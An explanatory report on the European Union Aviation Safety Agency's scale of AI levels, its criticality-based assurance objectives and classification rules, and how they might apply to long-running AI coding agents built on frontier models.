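# EASA's AI levels applied to agentic frontier systems

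## EASA's approach to AI and what an AI agent is

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body that judges whether aircraft, and much of the equipment and many of the organisations around them, are safe enough to operate in Europe. Since 2021 it has published guidance on approving products that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The guidance includes a scale of AI levels, which runs from systems that collect and analyse information in the background to systems that make decisions and carry them out with no person involved. EASA asks for more evidence for systems at higher levels and for systems whose failure would cause more harm.

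EASA did not write the scale for AI agents, which can take a goal from a person and work towards it for hours, running commands, reading the results and going on to the next step while the person does something else. The scale ties EASA's requirements to the authority a machine holds, but EASA has not said what it would require of such an agent. Any answer is an inference from its rules, and its reliability depends on how closely the agent resembles the aviation products that those rules describe.

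### Certification and the severity of a failure

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) lists the agency's core processes as certification, rulemaking, organisation approvals and standardisation. Rulemaking means drafting aviation law for the European Commission and writing the accompanying technical specifications. EASA and the national authorities use organisation approvals to vet the companies that design, build and maintain aircraft. Standardisation means checking that the national authorities apply the rules in the same way, which is EASA's job.

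Certification is the process that matters most here. A manufacturer, whom EASA calls the applicant, presents a design and agrees with EASA which requirements apply. The applicant then produces evidence, including analyses, ground and flight tests, and records of how its engineers wrote and checked the software. If EASA is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a certificate for the design. Later changes to the design also need approval.

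The amount of evidence a part needs depends on what would happen if it failed. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out the effect of losing each one or getting a wrong output from it, and grade that effect. The guidance that accompanies CS-25, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, sets out the grades below and the frequency that goes with each. The last column gives the matching development assurance level (DAL), which specifies how rigorously the applicant's engineers must work.

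| Severity | Effect of the failure | Tolerated frequency per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion or rarer | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | One in ten million or rarer | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries | One in a hundred thousand or rarer | C |
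| Minor | A slight loss of margin, or extra work well within the crew's abilities | May be more frequent | D |

A failure with no effect on safety gets level E, which carries no assurance requirements.

Pilots flying in cloud depend on the display that shows whether the wings are level and whether the nose points up or down. If it gave both pilots the same false picture, they could follow it into a dive in an otherwise healthy aircraft, so the failure is Catastrophic and the software behind the picture has to meet level A. A false picture on one side only is usually Hazardous, because the two pilots can notice that their displays disagree. The moving map on a passenger's seat-back screen gets level E, even though it may use similar graphics code. This procedure grades a component by its function and what depends on that function, not by how capable the component is.

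Aviation regulators use an assurance level as well as a frequency because software doesn't wear out at an estimable rate as hardware does; it doesn't wear out at all. A coding error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right inputs arrive, and nobody can put a credible failure rate on undiscovered errors. Regulators therefore grade the care taken in development. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, and at level A people other than the developers must check that the team has met many of them. Air traffic systems have a parallel scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1 (strictest) to 4 (lightest).

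Much of that rigour consists of tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing it against that requirement. There is little to trace in a trained model, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA judges that existing development assurance methods do not cover learning processes. For now, it also keeps machine learning out of the functions with the highest assurance levels.

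### The documents and their legal force

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. Since then it has published its technical work as "concept papers", which set out, ahead of any formal rule, the objectives it expects applicants to meet. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1, systems that assist a human. EASA intended it to show applicants early what the agency might expect of them and to provide a baseline for the higher levels. Roadmap 2.0 followed in May 2023. Issue 02 of the concept paper, the *Guidance* already mentioned, came out in March 2024 and added Level 2, systems that share tasks with a human and may act on their own under that person's oversight.

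EASA's concept papers are not law. EASA states in Issue 02 that the text is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. But the papers can still bind a particular company through a special condition, an extra requirement that EASA can write for one project when the design has a feature the existing rules did not foresee. EASA reports in its roadmap that it was already using its first two concept papers in this way by May 2023.

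The push towards binding rules came from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, which gives EASA its mandate, so that aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is doing this through rulemaking task RMT.0742. In the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA takes Issue 02 as its basis and plans four steps: a general framework, generic guidance on complying with it, adaptations for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes.

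The first product of that task is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains that the agency puts these drafts out for comment before it issues Opinions and Decisions. An Opinion proposes law to the European Commission, while a Decision adopts EASA's own technical specifications and guidance. NPA 2025-07 contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA expects to allow AI into further aviation domains later. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the generic framework to each domain.

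That second notice had not appeared by early October 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) described it as the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons over explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds guidance for Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human end user is remote or absent. EASA had published no final version by early October, so its Level 3 objectives, which would matter most if a long-running agent turned out to hold full authority, are still only proposed. The rules now moving toward legal force were developed from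 a paper that covers nothing above Level 2.

### Four building blocks

EASA sorts its demands in Issue 02 into four "building blocks". In the first, the *AI trustworthiness analysis*, the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, information security and ethical implications. *AI assurance* covers evidence about the AI itself, including how the applicant managed data and training, whether engineers and investigators can get an explanation of its results, and what the system records for monitoring and accident inquiries. *Human factors for AI* covers the explanations that people working with the system receive in operation and how they and the system divide the work. The last, *AI safety risk mitigation*, deals with the risk that remains when the AI is too much of a "black box" to satisfy the second and third blocks in full.

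Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. EASA adjusts the depth of the other three blocks to the AI level and to criticality, its term for how severe the consequences of a failure could be.

The newest idea in EASA's approach is learning assurance, a part of AI assurance that EASA offers as the replacement for tracing code to requirements. The applicant takes planned, systematic steps to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. These steps must also show that the trained model will generalise, meaning that it will perform adequately on operational data not used in training, and that it will stay robust under foreseeable conditions. EASA requires the applicant to define those conditions in advance, in writing, as the operational domain.

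The method therefore assumes a product with a stated purpose. EASA wrote Issue 02 for safety-related or environment-related applications within aviation. When EASA (2026) advised Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September on what to ask an applicant, its list began with the task the system supports, the decisions it may influence and the boundaries of its domain. The list also included the question "What should the system not be used for?", which has no short answer for a general-purpose AI model.

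EASA's guidance covers only some of the techniques used to build AI agents. Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and sets some first objectives for learning from unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, although developers of today's most capable models use it heavily. Proposed Issue 03 closes some of this gap. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft, EASA now includes large language models, the kind of model behind most AI agents, and allows a route for ready-made ones with strict limits on criticality. The same post quotes EASA as placing artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can "presently" certify, and describes the scope as systems for specific jobs in defined contexts. On that account, a language model could be used in a cockpit as a component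 with one job, but not as a general assistant that takes on whatever its user types.

### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose an online shop's checkout page sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault.

The agent is built around a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The model takes in and produces text. Given the developer's request and a list of available commands, it can output an instruction to open the file that handles payments, but it cannot open the file itself.

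The *scaffold* is ordinary software that passes the request to the model, carries out the command in the model's output, and adds the result to the model's next input. It repeats this cycle until the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches a time or cost limit. The scaffold also stores notes from earlier steps, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. It enforces permissions that determine which folders the commands may touch, whether they may reach the internet, and which of them need a person's approval.

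The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. To fix the double-charging fault, the agent might first search for the payment code and write a small test that reproduces the second charge. It then edits the code and runs the test. If the test fails, the error message goes back into the model, which makes another edit. The run may take a few steps or several hundred, and the developer does not need to watch any of them.

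A *deployment* is the agent together with its circumstances, including its users, its permissions, whoever supervises it and the setting in which it runs. The developer might run the agent on a copy of the shop's code and approve each edit before it takes effect, or she might give it the password to the live payment server on a Friday evening and read the log on Monday. The model and most of the scaffold are the same in both cases, but only the second lets a bad edit charge real customers all weekend.

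EASA divides aviation products in a similar way. In Issue 02, an "AI-based system" consists of conventional subsystems and at least one subsystem that contains an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded package of hardware and software built around one or more trained models. Existing rules cover the conventional parts, and the new objectives cover the constituent. A coding agent fits this division only loosely. Its model could count as the core of the constituent and its scaffold as mostly conventional software. But the model's output determines which conventional parts run, in what order and with what inputs, so an assessor could not approve the scaffold first and then examine the model by itself.

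Aviation companies can also use such an agent as a tool without putting it in an aircraft. EASA writes in the September paper that tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification, its term for formal acceptance of a tool, if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently. If a company relies on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. If the developer worked on flight software instead of a shop, whether the agent should meet such a standard would depend on whether a colleague had examined everything it produced, which could be a great deal of code after an unattended run of several hours.

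## What the AI levels mean and how one is assigned

A system's AI level depends on what the system does for its end user, the person who works with it in operation, and on how far that person can check and stop it. The level and the system's criticality together determine how much evidence EASA asks for. EASA sets out the levels and the rules for choosing one in Issue 02 of its concept paper, starting from an older model of how people and machines share work.

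### Four functions a machine can take over

In a model published in 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided human information processing into four stages and matched each with a function that a machine could perform. EASA adopts all four functions. *Information acquisition* is sensing and registering input data, as when a pilot coming in to land sees the runway. *Information analysis* is cognitive work such as holding facts in memory and drawing inferences from them, as when the pilot judges that the aircraft is too high. *Decision-making* is selecting among alternatives, such as continuing or going around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice, which the pilot does by moving the controls.

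In the 2000 model, a designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a landing aid might do all of the sensing and none of the deciding. Nuñez and colleagues, working on the HARVIS research project in 2019, added a distinction between a machine that supports a person in performing a function and a machine that performs it automatically. EASA kept that distinction and divided the automatic cases further, according to how well the end user can follow what the machine does and step in.

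The resulting single scale is convenient for a regulator but loses some detail. A system that does all of a pilot's sensing and analysis stays at Level 1A, however hard its output is to check. For example, a neural network that drew the display showing pilots whether the wings are level would be at this level, the lowest in Issue 02, and the only argument for treating it strictly would be how severe the consequences of a false picture are.

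### The six levels

The first three columns below follow EASA's classification table. The examples come from elsewhere in Issue 02, except the one for Level 3B, which is only an illustration.

| AI level | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A Human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full | A neural network estimates climb and descent rates, which improves predictions of where flights will be |
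| 1B Human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full | Software picks a radio frequency out of a controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot |
| 2A Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system steers an aircraft along a route while the pilots monitor it |
| 2B Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial | Proxima, an imagined virtual co-pilot, shares the work of flying with a single pilot |
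| 3A Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting | An operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable | A drone plans and flies deliveries with no operator |

Four words in the second column carry most of the weight, and EASA defines each by what the end user is able to do.

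- **Directed:** the end user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the end user can still monitor actively and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions in "relative independence". The two keep a shared picture of the situation. The definition no longer promises a cross-check of every decision.
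- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, upon an alert. Depending on events and on how the operation is set up, the end user may go back to partial or full authority.
- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

These definitions describe what the human is able to do. A pilot who doesn't cross-check the system's decisions still counts as directing it if the design gives her the means to check every one. Whether people can keep checking for hours is a separate problem.

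EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval, but this definition doesn't fully fit the table. At Level 2A, an automatic landing system that reaches the height at which a pilot would normally choose whether to land can decide to continue, without first asking the pilot. EASA still credits the pilot with full authority because she can follow what the system is doing and go around despite its decision. "Full" authority at Level 2A therefore has to mean that the end user can check and reverse each decision, even if she didn't approve it beforehand.

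### From information to action

A Level 1A system improves the end user's perception by sorting incoming information, combining it or making predictions from it, while a Level 1B system helps the end user choose a course of action. EASA allows a 1B system to present only some of the possible options. Letting the user accept or amend a suggested radio frequency is enough to qualify as Level 1B.

Daedalean, a company that builds machine-learning systems for aircraft, worked with EASA on a visual landing system that falls under Level 1A. A forward-looking camera films the ground in daylight and clear weather, and a neural network finds the runway. The system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, much as a radio landing aid would, but doesn't suggest what to do about it. If it advised the pilot to go around, it would be supporting a decision, which is Level 1B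 by EASA's definition.

Level 2A begins where the system itself decides or acts. The studies of Daedalean's system also discuss connecting it to an autopilot, which EASA associates with Levels 2 or 3. The network would still find runways in camera images, but the level would rise because the aircraft would follow the network's output without waiting for a pilot to act.

EASA is less clear about who may carry out an action at Level 1. In its overview of the levels, the end user implements all actions. The detailed guidance repeats this for Level 1B, but the next note permits automatic action at Level 1, depending on the concept of operations (the applicant's description of how people will use the system). According to the note, such action is "not relevant" to the classification.

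The radio-frequency assistant is hard to classify. After the pilot accepts its suggestion, she may tune the radio by hand, or the software may send the frequency straight to the aircraft's electronics. EASA puts the application at 1B and adds that the two versions will need different levels of assessment. But its description of Level 2A covers a system that automatically carries out a course of action the end user has chosen, and its example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach. By that description, the automatic version of the radio assistant could be 2A.

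One possible way to resolve this difficulty is to look at what remains to be done after the person agrees. Sending one accepted number to a radio leaves nothing to work out, whereas configuring an aircraft takes a series of steps. EASA doesn't make this distinction, though its phrase "course of actions" suggests it. The same difficulty arises with a coding agent that runs each command itself once a developer approves it.

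### Cooperation and collaboration

Both sublevels of Level 2 cover systems that can act and whose end user can intervene. EASA distinguishes them by the kind of teamwork between the user and the system.

At Level 2A, *cooperation*, the system helps the end user reach their own goal. The end user directs the system, which follows a division of tasks that its designers set in advance and reports what it is doing. The two do not need a shared understanding of the situation, and communication between them is less important.

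*Collaboration*, at Level 2B, means that the end user and the system work jointly towards a shared goal. They combine their information about the situation and can change their strategy, or who does what, as events unfold, so communication is essential. EASA calls the common understanding "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that an AI-based system has only a representation of the situation, not awareness.

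EASA breaks the work into goals, high-level tasks and tasks to describe who does what. "Manage flight profile" might be a goal, with "descend the aircraft" as a high-level task under it. During the descent, the system could control speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. A task can later pass from one to the other, but it never belongs to both at once.

The *allocation scheme* is the set of all tasks that either member could receive. EASA's example is a system in charge of altitude. It may have access to the flaps, the horizontal control surfaces, the thrust setting and the autopilot's reference altitude, but not to anything that has no effect on altitude. The *allocation pattern* is the set of tasks the system holds at a particular time, and it can change while the scheme stays the same. In the cruise, this system might only manage speed to hold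 its altitude. In the initial climb, it might also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust.

The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A 2A system can therefore do different things in different phases of flight if its designers specified them in advance. At 2B, the end user and the system can rearrange the scheme's tasks during the flight, but the system can't take on a new kind of task, even if the situation seems to call for one.

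When EASA wrote Issue 02, it found no Level 2 application outside research that was convincing enough to serve as a reference, so a task force of its scientific committee devised Proxima as an example of collaboration. Proxima is a virtual co-pilot for large transport aircraft with one pilot on board. In EASA's scenario, a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, the automatic flight controls fail during the descent, the autopilot disengages, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and, through cameras and sensors, the pilot's workload and condition. It may talk to the pilot, handle the radio, operate aircraft systems or manage the failure, and it adjusts its support as the pilot becomes busier.

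The pilot can oversee and override all of this, but EASA accepts that Proxima takes part of her authority over certain tasks. Its shared goals, use of natural language and ability to reallocate tasks in real time also place it at 2B. EASA describes the case as what the highest capabilities of such a system might look like, so it illustrates 2B but does not show that a product at that level could be approved yet.

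### Beyond the end user's full oversight

At Level 2, the end user must be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system. EASA calls this a "strong prerequisite" for both 2A and 2B. At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only when necessary to keep the operation safe. In EASA's example, a drone operator doesn't follow each drone's choices but ends a drone's flight when an alert shows that it is in trouble.

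The move to Level 3 also raises questions about who is accountable for the outcome. EASA holds that the end user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, and that current arrangements can stay in place. It expects that accountability will need to be considered separately when a system is given full authority.

In Issue 02, levels 3A and 3B differ only in whether there is an end user, and EASA presents that boundary as provisional. Taken literally, this distinction would keep an operation at 3A even if one operator were nominally in charge of a thousand drones. The definition of "safeguarded" requires a real ability to override after an alert, which might rule out a purely nominal operator, but EASA does not specify how many systems or how long a delay would be too much for oversight to count.

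### The rules for choosing a level

Before an applicant uses the table, EASA asks it to list the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and to indicate whether each will cooperate or collaborate with the system. The applicant then identifies the goals and high-level tasks that involve the system for each end user. The next step is to define the system's boundary, which differs by domain. On an aircraft, the system is a combination of related items that performs a specific function, while in air traffic management it also includes people and procedures.

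The applicant also writes the concept of operations, which covers the operational domain, the division of tasks between person and machine, and scenarios of use, including cases where the system performs badly. A functional analysis then breaks down the system's functions and assigns them to its parts. The applicant uses this material to classify the system and justify the result, as objective CL-01 requires.

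Under the guidance for CL-01, only a system that contains at least one machine-learning model gets an AI level. The applicant leaves out tasks that the human performs alone and tasks that belong to conventional subsystems, then classifies the remaining high-level tasks, which the end user carries out in interaction with the AI-based system.

EASA warns against dividing a system into small functions to classify it, because the resulting level could be too high. Daedalean's landing system, for example, crops the image around the runway, computes the runway's geometry and filters the estimate of the aircraft's position, and no pilot approves any of these steps. An assessor who classified them one by one might conclude that the system operates without supervision and belongs at Level 3B. But the pilot's task is landing, and the system supplies information for that task, so it is Level 1A.

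More than one level can apply when a system has several machine-learning parts or contributes to several tasks. The applicant then takes the highest level the system reaches "considering its full capability". For example, Proxima prepares information for the pilot, which is Level 1A, and configures the aircraft automatically, which EASA places at 2A. It also manages communication and failures at 2B, so the whole system is 2B. If the applicant is in doubt about a level, EASA tells it to assume the higher one.

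The ban on slicing keeps minor internal functions from raising the level, while the highest-level rule stops an applicant from averaging a powerful function with modest ones. An applicant can follow both by settling the high-level tasks first and then finding the highest AI level among them. The result depends a good deal on how the tasks are defined, since a broadly worded task can absorb a function that would have stood out by itself. EASA limits the applicant's freedom somewhat by defining a high-level task at the highest level at which the human and the system interact.

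Once assigned, the AI level is static. EASA contrasts this with automation levels, which can change during an operation. On an automation scale, a flight might rate high in the cruise, drop when the autopilot disconnects and rise again when the pilot re-engages it. Proxima remains a 2B system even when it only monitors the instruments during an uneventful cruise. The AI level is static because EASA uses it during development to help determine which objectives the applicant must meet, and the applicant cannot retrain and retest a model mid-flight if its role grows.

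A system takes the level of its highest-level function, even if crews seldom need that function, so an airline presumably couldn't lower the level just by using the simpler ones. An applicant who wanted a lower level would have to remove the highest-level function from the system before approval.

### Classifying Boeing's auto-taxi system

Boeing's auto-taxi system is a harder case than Proxima because a company is actually researching it and the rules don't clearly settle its level. It moves a large commercial aircraft around an airport, for example from the gate to the runway. EASA included it in Issue 02 under an innovation partnership with Boeing.

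On an ordinary flight, one of the two pilots steers on the ground. With auto-taxi, that pilot monitors the system instead. EASA's scenario is an arrival at Seattle-Tacoma International Airport:

1. The controller gives a taxi clearance by radio, which is permission to follow a stated route. The system picks out messages addressed to its own flight, processes the clearance and reads it back to the controller.
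2. The system locates the aircraft on the airport map, plans a route and displays it. The pilots confirm the route and activate the system.
3. The system operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. A laser sensor detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them.
4. If the controller changes the clearance on the way, the system adjusts the route where necessary and reads the change back.
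5. The system stops the aircraft at the gate. The pilots can override or disconnect it at any point before that.

The main end users are the two pilots. Boeing treats maintenance staff, controllers and training personnel as secondary for now. The pilots activate the system, monitor it and override it if they need to.

Auto-taxi controls the aircraft, so it is more than an advisory system and Level 1 does not apply. It performs a predefined job that serves the crew's goal of reaching a particular place on the airfield safely. The pilots and the system don't pass tasks back and forth. This arrangement counts as cooperation, so the proposed classification is Level 2A.

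The readback complicates the classification because the system speaks to the controller automatically, without separate approval from a pilot. EASA concedes in its annex that this step hands authority to the machine and leaves the pilots with partial authority, which is characteristic of Level 2B. It still keeps the system at 2A, reasoning that a system should receive the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few features of a higher level shouldn't raise it.

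That is hard to reconcile with CL-01, under which the highest level counts and doubt favours the higher one. The table distinguishes 2A from 2B by authority, and a system that leaves its end users with partial authority matches the 2B row. 2A is still a reasonable reading if the highest-level rule compares whole functions, because apart from the readback, the system lacks what 2B requires. It has no shared goals to negotiate and doesn't reallocate tasks in real time. The annex also has less weight than the guidance on CL-01. EASA included the use cases to test whether its objectives are practical, and the auto-taxi text leaves the classification of any particular system to a case-by-case discussion between applicant and regulator.

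The system needs no approval for the readback or for steering around a baggage cart, but only the readback counts as a loss of authority. The difference is that a pilot who dislikes the manoeuvre can brake while it is happening, but can correct a wrong readback only after the controller has heard it. Override protects the end user's authority only while the action can still be stopped. CL-01 has no separate rule for actions that take effect at once, and the "most closely aligns" test would let a system perform a few of them without changing level.

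### Level 0 and other changes in Proposed Issue 03

The scale in Issue 02 starts at 1A, so it has no lower level for a system that analyses data in the background. The June 2026 draft adds Level 0. In its September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA calls this level "non-decisional information automation" and describes it as AI that acquires and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user or being linked to decision-making.

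*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters, separates Levels 0 and 1 only by whether an end user is in direct contact with the system. EASA's September wording seems to add a second condition by also ruling out a link to decisions. The difference could matter for the climb-rate network in the table of levels.

That network feeds predictions of each flight's path through space and time, which airlines, controllers and the managers of Europe's air traffic network all use. EASA's account of the project gives a rough estimate of 300 million predictions a day, so people can't be looking at most of them. In Issue 02, EASA justified Level 1A by saying that the network only makes the predictions more precise and suggests no action, and that any decisions based on them come after "many indirections". The network looks like a candidate for Level 0 if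 direct contact is the only test, but it probably stays at 1A if any link to a decision rules out Level 0, since people do make decisions based on those predictions.

The draft also appears to loosen the description of Level 2. Issue 02 leaves the end user with full authority at 2A and partial authority at 2B. According to the summary, the new text describes all of Level 2 as a "progressive release of partial authority", with the human keeping control and able to override at any moment. The summary also reserves the term "human-AI teaming" for 2B, whereas Issue 02 applies it to both 2A and 2B. If partial authority can now begin at 2A, Boeing's automatic readback would no longer be out of place there, but the boundary between 2A and 2B would be less clear and would have to depend more on shared goals and communication.

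Level 3 is still divided into 3A and 3B. The draft adds ways of overseeing these systems, either by a remote person who responds to alerts or by a separate system that takes that person's place. In both cases, the AI-based system has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

The November 2025 rulemaking proposal keeps the same basis for classification. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their "level of authority", with safety impact as an additional criterion.

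## How EASA's demands grow with AI level and criticality

EASA lists 130 objectives in Issue 02, and no project has to meet all of them. Chapter D explains which ones an applicant must meet, based mainly on the AI level of the system and the assurance level of the item that contains the machine-learning model. An item is a piece of software or hardware that engineers develop as a unit.

EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality. A neural network that generated the attitude display would combine Level 1A with DAL A. A virtual assistant that shared control of the cabin lights with the crew could have a higher AI level, 2B, but very low criticality.

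### How the grid works

Chapter D is mostly one long table, with a row for each objective and a column for each grade of assurance. Depending on the cell, the applicant should satisfy the objective "with independence", should satisfy it without that condition, or has discretion over it. In aviation practice, "with independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. EASA also marks each objective as applying at all AI levels, from 1B upwards, from 2A upwards, or only at 2B. No mark removes an objective at a higher level, so the list can only get longer as the system gains authority.

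| Building block | Objectives | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI trustworthiness analysis | 21 | Intended use, classification, safety, information security, ethics |
| AI assurance | 63 | Requirements, data, training, testing, implementation, explanations for engineers and investigators |
| Human factors for AI | 44 | Explanations for end users, teamwork, speech and gesture, errors and failures |
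| AI safety risk mitigation | 2 | Extra protection where the other evidence falls short |

Some objectives depend on design choices. Fourteen of the human factors objectives apply only if people speak or gesture to the system. Three cover the reuse of trained models, including ready-made ones, and two cover surrogate models, which stand in for a slower reference model. One data-labelling objective has separate versions for supervised and unsupervised learning. A system with an ordinary screen and a purpose-built model trained on labelled data would therefore have to meet at most 110 objectives, and its AI level or criticality could reduce that number further.

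EASA also sets out eight provisions for organisations, which don't appear in the grid. They include an ethics review board, a continuous safety assessment based on in-service data, and access for outside auditors. A company would have to consider these whether it has one modest AI product or several critical ones.

### What a higher AI level adds

The AI assurance objectives would make sense for almost any trained model, whether a pilot reads its output or an autopilot follows it. The applicant collects data that match the operating conditions (DM-01), keeps training and test data apart (DM-06), measures the trained model's performance on the test data (LM-09) and checks that it copes with adverse conditions (LM-13). The human factors objectives concern the person working with the system, and many of them are useful only once the system advises, acts or negotiates. What each one presupposes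 about the system suggests the AI level at which it begins to matter.

At Level 1B, the end user needs a basis for accepting or rejecting the system's proposal. EXP-12 requires the applicant to define explanations that let the user assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when those explanations appear, taking into account how little time the user may have.

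At level 2A, the system acts for itself, so the user also has to keep track of what it is doing. HF-01 covers the system's representation of the situation. HF-04 covers the system's ability to request a cross-check from the user when procedures require someone to validate its decision. In its guidance on errors, EASA wants applicants at both 2A and 2B to show in user trials that the system's representation matches the user's awareness of the situation.

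The most unusual requirements apply to collaborative (2B) systems. HF-03 requires support for shared situation awareness, and HF-09 requires the system to be able to accept changes to the task allocation pattern, which is unnecessary at 2A because designers fix the pattern in advance. EASA also expects a 2B system to be able to "present arguments" for its preferred outcome, and a corollary to HF-06 requires it to be able to process the end user's arguments and act on them. Under HF-07, the system also oversees the user. It should detect poor decision-making in a time-critical situation, raise an alert and help.

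A higher AI level mainly adds human factors duties, but it also has some effect on ethics objectives and safety risk mitigation. In the slide presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, marks some ethics objectives as starting at Level 1 and others at Level 2. EASA also tells applicants that a higher AI level makes them more likely to need safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that shuts the AI off and hands over to a conventional backup.

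For aircraft certification, EASA expected in March 2024 that Levels 1A, 1B and 2A would need no change to the regulatory framework. It expected 2B to need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications, because the user gives up part of their authority. An applicant who moves from 2A to 2B could therefore have to wait for new rules as well as produce more evidence.

### What higher criticality adds

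Criticality mainly affects the AI assurance block. In the grid, about two dozen of the block's 63 objectives appear to become optional in the two columns for the lowest criticality, while hardly any of the human factors objectives do. Whatever the criticality, the applicant still tests the model on data held back from training (LM-09), checks its behaviour against its requirements (LM-10), verifies its robustness (LM-13) and records operational data so that investigators can explain what happened (EXP-09).

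The objectives that seem not to apply to low-criticality items include quantified bounds on generalisation (LM-04 and LM-14), evidence that the training process is reproducible (LM-07-SL) and the ability to monitor whether inputs stay within the limits the applicant declared (EXP-05). The applicant therefore shows that the model passed its tests, and only for more critical items must also give reasons to expect similar performance on data the model was not tested on.

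A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than it did in testing. The simplest version applies to a finished model tested on *n* independent examples it has never seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). For 10,000 images and a δ of 1%, that margin is about 1.5 percentage points, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images. Consecutive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent examples.

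Such a bound is far too loose by itself to support the failure rates aviation requires, even for a Major failure. The rest of the system has to catch many of the network's errors. The bound also holds only if the new data come from the same conditions as the test data, so the applicant has to define those conditions carefully.

DM-08 and LM-16 concern that definition and the completeness of testing. They refer to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the operational domain as it applies to the AI constituent. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain inside the ODD. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, or hypercubes, and checking data density and model stability.

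Splitting three parameters, such as distance, height and sun angle, into ten intervals each gives 1,000 boxes to fill. Ten parameters give ten billion, more than any flight-test campaign could fill. The paper calls this evidence of completeness a "significant engineering hurdle" in high-dimensional domains. An applicant could merge parameters or argue that some of them don't affect the output, but would have to defend each simplification.

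In domains that use security assurance levels, EASA applies a separate scale to its three information security objectives, which include identifying AI-specific threats and verifying the controls against them. A system could therefore face light demands on its training but heavier ones on its protection against tampering.

### The limits on criticality

For now, EASA will not accept machine-learning items at certain high assurance levels, however much evidence an applicant provides. The table below shows how the three scales line up. AL is a second scale for air traffic software and is unrelated to AI levels.

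| Aircraft | Air traffic, SWAL | Air traffic, AL | Accepted under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | SWAL 1 | AL 1 | None |
| DAL B | – | AL 2 | None |
| DAL C | SWAL 2 | AL 3 | DAL C only |
| – | SWAL 3 | AL 4 | Both |
| DAL D | SWAL 4 | AL 5 | Both |

In the third row, EASA sets the same objectives for DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 but accepts only the aircraft item, DAL C. If about two dozen assurance objectives become optional below that row, they are currently mandatory only for aircraft items at DAL C, since every air traffic item that EASA would accept falls in the two less demanding columns.

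EASA says it set the limit because it has little experience applying the guidance and because there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality. It intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience. Its other restrictions follow from the scope of Issue 02, which has no objectives for reinforcement learning or for Level 3.

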